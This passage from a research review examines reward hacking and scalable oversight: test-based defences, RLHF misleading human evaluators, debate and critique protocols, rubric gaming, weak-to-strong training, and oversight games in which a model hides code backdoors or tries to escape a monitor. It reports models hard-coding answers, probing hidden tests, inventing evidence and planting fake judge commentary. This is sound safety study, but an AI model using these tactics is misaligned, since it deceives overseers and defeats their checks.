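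Such a drop can overstate cheating if the stricter setup also blocks legitimate resources. Some cheating can also remain after a small drop, because a block closes only the routes its designers thought of. Rogero describes how, when the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried other commands. Developers can look for further routes before training. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled a checklist of eight recurring flaw patterns from past incidents and built a system that directs coding agents to search benchmarks for exploits.

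2. **Hold out tests.** Hidden tests remove the payment for hard-coding visible answers. The evidence that they help with detection is weaker. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, let agents work on programming problems where they could easily hard-code answers or edit the tests. Hidden tests added very little to what a language-model judge could already detect. A judge can often recognise a list of hard-coded answers by reading the code, so this result may not hold for subtler errors.

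A policy can also learn what hidden tests contain over thousands of attempts, because each reward shows whether an attempt passed. Or an agent may extract the tests directly. METR found that Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Developers should therefore replace the tests regularly and keep a second hidden set that never affects the reward.

3. **Audit passes.** People or a model should read a sample of passing solutions, particularly those with unusually high scores. Gabor and colleagues found their judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. METR compared two ways of finding hacks on one set of runs from an earlier Claude model. Both methods found the same two hacks, a monitoring model found two more, and a search for unusually high scores found one more.

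The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hacks both methods missed. The monitor found four and the score search found three, with two in common. If the methods miss hacks independently, the estimated total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. The true number could be much higher, since a subtle hack with an ordinary score could escape both. Both methods also raised many false alarms, so people had to review what they flagged. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as cheating. In one task, o3 often tried to read answers that did not exist, and the evaluators decided to count this as hacking.

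4. **Penalise confirmed exploits.** Suppose an undetected hack earns 1 point, and a detected one loses P points. If the detection rate is d, the average reward for hacking is (1 − d) − dP. This is lower than the zero points for an honest failure only if

   $$P>\frac{1-d}{d}$$

The penalty needed to deter a hack rises from just over 0.11 points for a blatant one with a 90% detection rate to more than 19 for a subtle one with a 5% detection rate. With a 19-point penalty, an honest solution that has a 2% chance of a false alarm earns only 0.98 − 0.02 × 19 = 0.60 points on average, so large penalties are safe only once a hack is confirmed.

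According to Rogero, work by the Qwen team suggests that penalising specific patterns of hacking reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it. As with penalties from a reasoning monitor, the count may fall partly because the detector misses some hacks. For this reason, METR suggests using a detected hack to repair the scoring function instead of penalising the model.

5. **State the intent.** The task should say what counts as a solution and which shortcuts the designers forbid. This costs little, but its effect is unreliable. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* tested o3 20 times with each of several instructions on one task. A summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Reward Hacking*, gives similar comparisons for tasks that have no honest solution:

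   | Model and test | Hacking rate without an instruction | With an instruction not to hack |
   |---|---|---|
   | o3, one optimisation task | 80% | 70% |
   | Opus 4.6, impossible coding tasks | 45.0% | 37.5% |
   | Mythos Preview, impossible coding tasks | 37.5% | 20.0% |
   | Opus 4.6, impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% |
   | Mythos Preview, impossible computer-use tasks | 13.3% | 3.8% |

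When instructed to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, o3 hacked in 95% of runs. With 20 runs per instruction, the differences between o3's rates could all be due to chance. The instruction appears to have reduced hacking by Mythos Preview considerably, but Opus 4.6 hacked more with it on computer-use tasks.

A higher score after a clearer instruction may also reflect better understanding. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models in small grid worlds that have a visible reward and a hidden measure of the intended behaviour. In a boat race, telling one Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of about 45. Its visible reward also rose, from −20 to 7, which shows that the model had been playing badly by both measures rather than sacrificing the intended behaviour to gain reward.

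During training, telling a model not to hack can backfire if the tests still reward hacks, because the model then earns reward for disobeying. Inoculation prompting avoids this, but Rogero notes that it has known gaps and that its developers recommend it only alongside other defences. A prohibition is therefore better suited to environments that have passed the earlier checks, and inoculation to those where developers know some exploits remain.

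## Using critique and debate to label answers people cannot judge alone

When no program can check an answer, developers usually rely on people's approval, either directly or through a reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people can't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. The team used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks where it could independently establish the correct answer.

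In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team trained against two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on such arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. In the second task, the model wrote programs. The team had too few human verdicts on code to fit a reward model, so it based the reward on how people check programs. Because its evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the team gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed a problem's two simplest tests.

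Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
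| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The trained models had become better at appearing correct. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's invented evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code, and wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full test suite and the original model's passed 58%, yet the trained model's program passed the evaluator's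 tests and the original's failed.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This means the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The size of the effect may differ for larger models or for evaluators with more time, and the programming result is based on only ten people.

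### Four ways to reach a verdict

Later work has mostly tried to help the judge. Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the largest sum of any run of one or more consecutive numbers in a list. The policy's program keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and returns the highest total seen, starting from zero. It correctly returns 4 for the list 2, −1, 3, but it returns 0 for −3, −1, where the right answer is −1.

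A **single judge** reads the task and the program and gives a verdict. If it tries only the first list, it approves.

In **consultancy**, one model also argues to the judge. It might explain that a run with a negative total can't help the numbers after it, so resetting is safe. The argument sounds complete but leaves out lists with no positive numbers. Some experimenters assign the consultant a side, so it defends a wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, it defends its own answer.

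A **judge with a critic** reads the answer and an independent critique, such as "for −3, −1 the program returns 0 instead of −1". A judge that couldn't have found this bug can still confirm it, because checking the critique takes only two steps of arithmetic.

In **debate**, a proposer and a critic argue, and each earns reward for winning. If the judge's verdict gives the proposer a reward of r, the critic gets 1 − r. For example, the proposer might reply that an empty run sums to zero, and the critic would point to the rule that a run must contain a number.

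That reward rule gives the critic a reason to object even when the program is correct. It might complain that a correct program crashes on an empty list, although the task rules out empty lists. A judge that trusts the critic without checking the complaint against the task will then reject the program.

### The theoretical case for debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Guan and Hou (2026) summarise the proposal's main theoretical result in *When Debate Fails*: if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, even if solving them takes exponential time.

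The judge can do this because it follows only one branch of the argument. Suppose a proposer claims that the 1,024 entries in a ledger add up to 50,000, when the true total is 49,000. The proposer must give subtotals for the two halves, and if these add up to 50,000, at least one of them must be false. The critic picks a false one, the proposer splits that half in the same way, and after ten splits a single entry remains. The judge has checked ten additions and one entry instead of adding up 1,024 entries.

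To play perfectly, the critic must know which half is false, and finding out may take more computation than it has. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed part of this problem by designing protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomial computation and a dishonest side gains nothing from having exponentially more, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

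**Obfuscated arguments**, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, are a harder problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps and leave the flaw in one that is practically impossible to refute. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. For example, a debater could make a simple arithmetic claim depend on factoring very large numbers.

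Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with prover–estimator debate. It has four steps:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the debate continues there.
4. When a subclaim is simple enough, a trusted checker settles it.

The estimator can doubt an argument's conclusion without locating the false step. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give every step a 99% probability. The prover gains only by choosing a step whose probability is badly wrong, and it can't identify one. If errors in the steps are independent, the whole argument then has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

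The guarantee requires that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the conclusion. The 100-step argument breaks this condition, because lowering each step from 100% to 99% takes the conclusion from certain to unlikely. A true claim whose only known proof is equally long and fragile would also break it, so the protocol gives an honest prover no guarantee in that case. The theory also assumes that the estimator responds optimally to the prover.

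Guan and Hou tried to train such a system on questions about long passages, with 1-billion-parameter models as prover and estimator. They report that the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative strategies, and they argue that scale alone doesn't explain this. Models that small may be unable to break a claim into useful parts, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger ones. It does show that the right incentives don't guarantee that training will produce the honest strategy.

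### Better labels for fixed answers

Early experiments tested whether debate helps a judge label existing answers. According to Elasky and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found gains in 2024 when the judge couldn't see the passage under discussion, so part of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as judges and compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything.

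The choice of judge also affects such comparisons. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in an earlier experiment believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look particularly bad. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore trained a calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Debate was still the only protocol with a significant positive trend in judge accuracy as debaters became stronger, according to the talk.

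Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each pair, the stronger model wrote and defended an answer, another copy of it acted as critic, and the weaker model judged. The judge could see the task and the answer. The critic could agree with the answer, so neither copy had to argue against its own assessment.

The team scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying correct answers and one for identifying wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores poorly on this measure. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, such a judge is 70% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.82 and 0, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.41.

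The last two columns below show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checks: consultancy | Judge checks: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
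| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which the team considers the safer estimate. In the three successful pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong answers the judge approved by 7 to 10 points and left the share of correct answers it rejected about the same. Fewer wrong approvals make for a better reward, because approving a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it. However, the balance between the two kinds of error depends on how strict the judge was to begin with. Opus 4.5 had been too sceptical, and adding only the critic's opening to the answer made it approve 33 points more of the correct answers but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

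Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, a judge that saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time as one that saw the full debate. A single critique may therefore be enough for labelling fixed answers, and it takes fewer steps than a full debate.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of simply trusting them. In the earlier example of the largest-sum program, the judge would have to work out independently what the program returns for −3, −1. Both conditions failed in each of the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

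A better judge can bring most of the benefit of debate. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model raised macro-F1 under consultancy from 0.69 to 0.81, while macro-F1 under debate stayed near 0.83. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Adding a second consultant didn't help, so the benefit of debate came from the critic's independent check and not just from more text.

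In the successful pairs, the judge's final macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. The labels were therefore about as good as the critic's own judgement, and the protocol added little to it. The experiment did not reward the critic for misleading the judge. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's post about the work, objected that the method was closer to a grader with extra steps than to adversarial debate. The team agreed that it was not adversarial.

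The post also reports that the team abandoned APPS, a set of programming problems, because its answers were of poor quality. Wen and colleagues had used APPS to decide which programs were correct, so their programming figures are less certain than their question-answering figures.

### People who already trust the model

Human judges bring their own expectations. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned an early ChatGPT model, then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was correct on three of the four questions.

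Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its initial answer. In the 192 cases where that answer was wrong, people chose the right one 72 times, or 37.5%. Given their overall accuracy, they must have chosen correctly in about 82% of the cases where it was right.

Always accepting the model's answer would be 75% accurate but useless as a reward, because every answer would receive the same score. People's verdicts carry only a little information, since they accepted about 82% of the model's correct answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones. Some of that difference came from the model, which supported the correct answer during at least 20 of the 72 conversations.

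Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement over their first answers wasn't significantly larger. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments helped when the model was wrong. Overall, they also made people's stated probabilities less accurate. In a second study, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

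Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with human judges that had more encouraging results. They found that people probably did well partly because they knew some answers the model didn't, so they could ignore it on those questions and defer to it on the rest. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. A developer who tests an oversight method should therefore compare it with simply deferring to the model, and use questions on which the judges have no special knowledge.

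### Training against the verdict

Even if labels for a fixed set of answers become more accurate, the reward may become unreliable once a policy trains against it. A trick that always convinces the judge may be too rare at first to affect the judge's measured accuracy, but training can make it common.

A critic might expose such tricks, but training can also reward it for inventing flaws. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested which effect is stronger in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the model, as proposer, earned the share of votes in the answer's favour. In the debate runs, the same model also learned to act as critic and earned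 the remaining share in that role. The team used the known answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run where they supplied the reward.

| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

With the judge alone, the policy learned to insert commentary that posed as the judge's. About 90% of its answers contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy didn't develop these habits, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

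The gain in peak accuracy is small. The more valuable result is that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak, since a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy peaks. But part of that stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer, so the policy had probably been optimised less by any given step. The team also pooled only three runs without a critic and four with one.

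The critic also hacked the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

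An instruction in the standard prompt to confirm correct solutions was not enough to make the critic keep doing so. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely did by the end, because it was rewarded for objecting. It raised a mix of real gaps in the argument and quibbles about the wording of the problem.

The team then weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge's verdicts stayed more reliable with a critic than without one, and letting the proposer rebut the critic made them more reliable still. Elasky and colleagues had seen no benefit from rebuttals, but they tested fixed answers and never rewarded the critic for bluffing. With the weakened judge, the trained critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution, which the proposer could correct in its rebuttal.

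A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows that the value of critique depends heavily on the judge's willingness to check. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. A critic can therefore identify the right answer and still fail to improve the reward.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a test that takes less compute because it uses selection instead of training. The team sampled 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated best-of-n for the proposer and the critic separately. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and a rebuttal raised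 accuracy further. On formal proofs, though, the rebuttal lowered accuracy.

In that experiment, an ordinary prompted critic worked about as well as one selected for winning. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer was no better than using the judge alone. The results may conflict because the optimisation pressure differed. Best-of-20 applies at most about 2 nats of optimisation pressure and selects answers to each problem separately, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn a trick that works on every problem. A protocol that fails under best-of-n is probably unsafe to train against, but one that passes still needs to be tested in training.

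These training results all come from tasks with checkable answers, and a plausible argument may be much harder to refute in research planning or policy advice. Success can also fall as the gap in ability between the judge and the model being trained grows. Before training, developers can measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. During training, they can mix in problems with known answers, keep those answers out of the reward, and track the judge's error rates. A rise in approvals of wrong solutions suggests that the proposer is misleading the judge, and a rise in rejections of right ones suggests that the critic is.

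## Decomposition, weak supervisors and the gap between overseer and model

A critic is little help to a judge who can't follow the criticism, or who has far too much work to check. Developers then have three other options. They can split the judgement into parts an overseer can manage. They can train a strong model on a weaker overseer's labels and hope it learns the task instead of the overseer's mistakes. Or they can build a chain of overseers, each only slightly weaker than the model it oversees.

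### Splitting the judgement into parts

Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed **iterated amplification** in 2018. In this method, a person splits a hard task into easier ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes weaker AI helpers doing the easier tasks, which lets the person achieve more than they could alone. Training then teaches the helpers to do what the person achieved with their help, and the cycle repeats with harder tasks.

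**Recursive reward modelling**, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses helpers to evaluate work. A person who can't judge a long program alone might have one helper check its security and another check its speed, then give a verdict. A reward model learns from such verdicts, and a policy trained against it can help judge harder work.

Both methods fail if errors build up. Suppose a helper answers simple questions correctly 99.5% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and the person never catches one. The person will then correctly answer a question that depends on ten simple ones 95% of the time. If the next helper learns to answer such questions with that accuracy, a question that depends on ten of them will be answered correctly 61% of the time, and after one more round the figure falls below 1%. The person therefore has to catch errors while combining the answers,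 which may be as hard as judging the final answer directly.

Dung and Mai explain that the argument for amplification's safety depends on the final model getting all its abilities from human supervision. Today's models learn most of their abilities in pretraining, before this supervision begins, so the argument doesn't directly apply to them.

**Process rewards** score each step of an answer. They can catch a correct answer with an invented derivation, which Wang and colleagues identify as a weakness of rewards that check only the result. The rule for combining the scores creates its own incentives. Suppose a judge scores every sound step at 0.98:

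| Rule | Solution with 5 steps | Same solution padded to 20 steps | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 4.9 | 19.6 | Padding |
| Multiply the scores | 0.90 | 0.67 | Leaving steps out |
| Take the lowest score | 0.98 | 0.98 | Neither, but one bad step costs as much as ten |

Whichever rule developers choose, they still need a reliable judge of steps. The judge may be a neural reward model, but DeepSeek-AI avoided such models for reasoning tasks after seeing them exploited during large-scale training.

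### Earning points on a rubric without quality

A **rubric** is a written list of weighted criteria. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each one, and the reward, in the form that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, is the share of the total weight earned:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise.

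Suppose the task is to write a report advising a town council on whether to repair or replace a bridge. A policy might write any of these:

- **A vague report** gives the cost of repair only, calls safety the council's priority, promises to limit disruption, mentions flooding, traffic and heritage, and recommends repair. One of its figures is wrong.
- **An invented report** supplies everything the rubric asks for, but the replacement cost and the closure time are made up.
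- **An honest report** gives both costs from real quotations and explains which option is safer. It says that the closure time depends on a survey, and leaves out heritage because the bridge has no protected status.

| Criterion | Weight | Vague report, lenient judge | Vague report, strict judge | Invented report, strict judge | Honest report, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the costs of repair and replacement | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
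| Explains why the recommended option is safer | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| States how long the bridge will be closed | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Discusses flooding, traffic and heritage | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Makes a clear recommendation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains no false claims | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | 12 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

A stricter judge stops the vague report from earning full marks, but it still scores the invented report above the honest one because the rubric rewards the invented report more. The honest report scores higher only if the criterion on false claims has a weight above 4, or more than 27% of the total.

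In the real rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, criteria that reward an answer for containing something held 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check truth or forbid something held 8.6%. During training with a strong judge, the share of criteria that the policy satisfied rose by 14.9 percentage points for the first kind and fell by 2.0 points for the second.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and a panel of three stronger models unanimously disagreed. In 36.0% of them the judge gave credit when only part of a compound requirement was met, in 34.6% it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match. The weaker of their two judges made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

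The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, limited this exploitation. On medical questions, the panel rejected 15–21% of newly credited criteria throughout training, with no upward trend. With the weaker judge, the rejection rate rose to 65%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end.

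That improvement is less reassuring than it looks, because HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics that mostly reward answers for including particular content. The policy trained with the stronger judge beat the original model on 85.8% of prompts when the panel used the training rubrics, but lost on 78.4% when the panel judged without them. The team trained each configuration only once and acknowledges that it has not shown that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline.

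Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it could always see the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The signal can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, because its standard is answers written to that rubric.

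Developers can also repair a rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes, or vary it during training. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random criteria at each step, so the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. This may make a judge's mistake on one criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. In the bridge example, the invented report beats the honest one whichever single criterion the developer leaves out. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied such failures by planting known biases in a rubric judge, which makes it possible to identify when hacking begins.

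### Training a strong model on weak labels

People may one day have to label work that they can't judge well even in parts. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by using a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The **performance gap recovered** (PGR) is

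$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 72% and the ceiling 84%, the PGR is 12/24, or 50%. A student that copied its supervisor would have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues expected students to do better because a large pretrained model may already represent the task well, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do.

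Their students, from the GPT-4 family, almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
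| Predicting the preferences used to train ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training without labels |

The confidence term reinforces the student's own predictions even when they contradict its supervisor's labels. This helps when the student is right and the supervisor is wrong, but it could also entrench the student's confident mistakes.

The last row matters most for building rewards, and it has the weakest results. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the reward models and did not train policies against them. Even a much higher PGR would therefore not show whether the reward models stay accurate when a policy is optimised against them.

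The students also overfitted to their supervisors' errors. When the gap between them was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the weak model needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that the strong model should not train on its labels for too long.

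The effect of a wider gap between supervisor and student varies by task. With a fixed supervisor, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks and less on chess. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that in image classification, the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

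A student can learn more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion. Supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy and trained students 82.5%, against a ceiling of 86.3%, so the students recovered 46% of the gap between the supervisors' average and the ceiling.

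Goel and colleagues compared models by how often they agree beyond chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they do so on 91%, they have half of the possible agreement beyond chance and score 0.5. The measure Goel and colleagues used also takes into account the models' output probabilities and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

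Students gained less the more similar they were to their supervisors (correlation −0.85), though the correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for differences in accuracy. The students also learned things that the ceiling model, which was trained on correct labels, did not. They were right on 42.2% of the examples that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. The usual ceiling may therefore understate how much a student can gain from a well-chosen supervisor.

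Similarity also affects judges. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

Across 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued since 2025, a more capable overseer will find more errors overall but may miss more of those that the model it oversees also misses. These results are all correlations, and Goel and colleagues say that proving the cause would require making models less similar without making them less capable.

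### Oversight in stages

In the chess experiments, weak supervision worked better when the gap between supervisor and student was small, so Burns and colleagues also trained through two models of intermediate size. Each model learned from the previous one's labels. This helped considerably on chess, slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to oversee a Houdini, which tries to evade it:

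| Game | Guard | Houdini | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers looking for the Mafia member | One Mafia member hiding among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge deciding which side is right | Two debaters on opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor checking a program | A programmer who hides a fault that the tests miss | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor trying to contain a company's AI | The AI, trying to escape in a simulated story | 9.4% |

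The gap is in Elo points. Each model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game, and the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

where E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a Houdini 400 points ahead leaves the Guard with 9%. The gap in the table is in general ability, which the team took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The team then fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each game, so 400 general points can mean a much larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

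Elasky and colleagues report that debate has the highest success rate of the four games, at 51.7%. That is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Random Guards almost never win the other three games, so the four rates don't show that debate is the safest method.

Each rate already assumes the best number of stages. More stages make each one easier, but all of them must succeed. Suppose a Guard leads an equally capable Houdini by 300 game points, each point of general ability adds one game point in either role, and the final Houdini is 600 points more capable than the first Guard:

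| Stages | Gap per stage | Guard's chance at each stage | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 300 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 200 | 64% | 26% |
| 4 | 150 | 70% | 24% |

The chain works best with three stages, but it still fails about three times in four. Without the initial advantage, a single stage works best and succeeds 3% of the time. For three stages to succeed 90% of the time, each Guard would need a 96.5% chance of success, equivalent to a lead of about 580 game points.

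Estimated success falls further as the gap grows, so a developer who has shown that an overseer works for one model needs to repeat the test for a more capable one. The calculation also assumes that the stages are independent, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real stages may not be. The evidence on similar mistakes suggests that a fault missed at one stage may be missed again at the next.

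The percentages are rough. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards, so the 10% estimate appears to depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the games played. The team also only prompted models to act as Houdinis, without training them to win. A policy trained against an overseer could learn tricks that a prompted model never tries.

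### Rewarding a model for deceiving its overseer

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* trains a model against its overseer in a task based on the word game CodeNames. The model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program guesses words in order of similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true reward is the number of good words the program guesses.

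The researchers gave a simulated overseer one of three flaws. A lazy overseer ignores two good words, a negligent one ignores two bad words, and a biased one halves the similarity of two bad words to the clue. They then compared three protocols:

- **Overseer alone:** the overseer estimates the score from the clue.
- **Consultancy:** the model lists the words its clue targets, so the overseer no longer has to search the good words.
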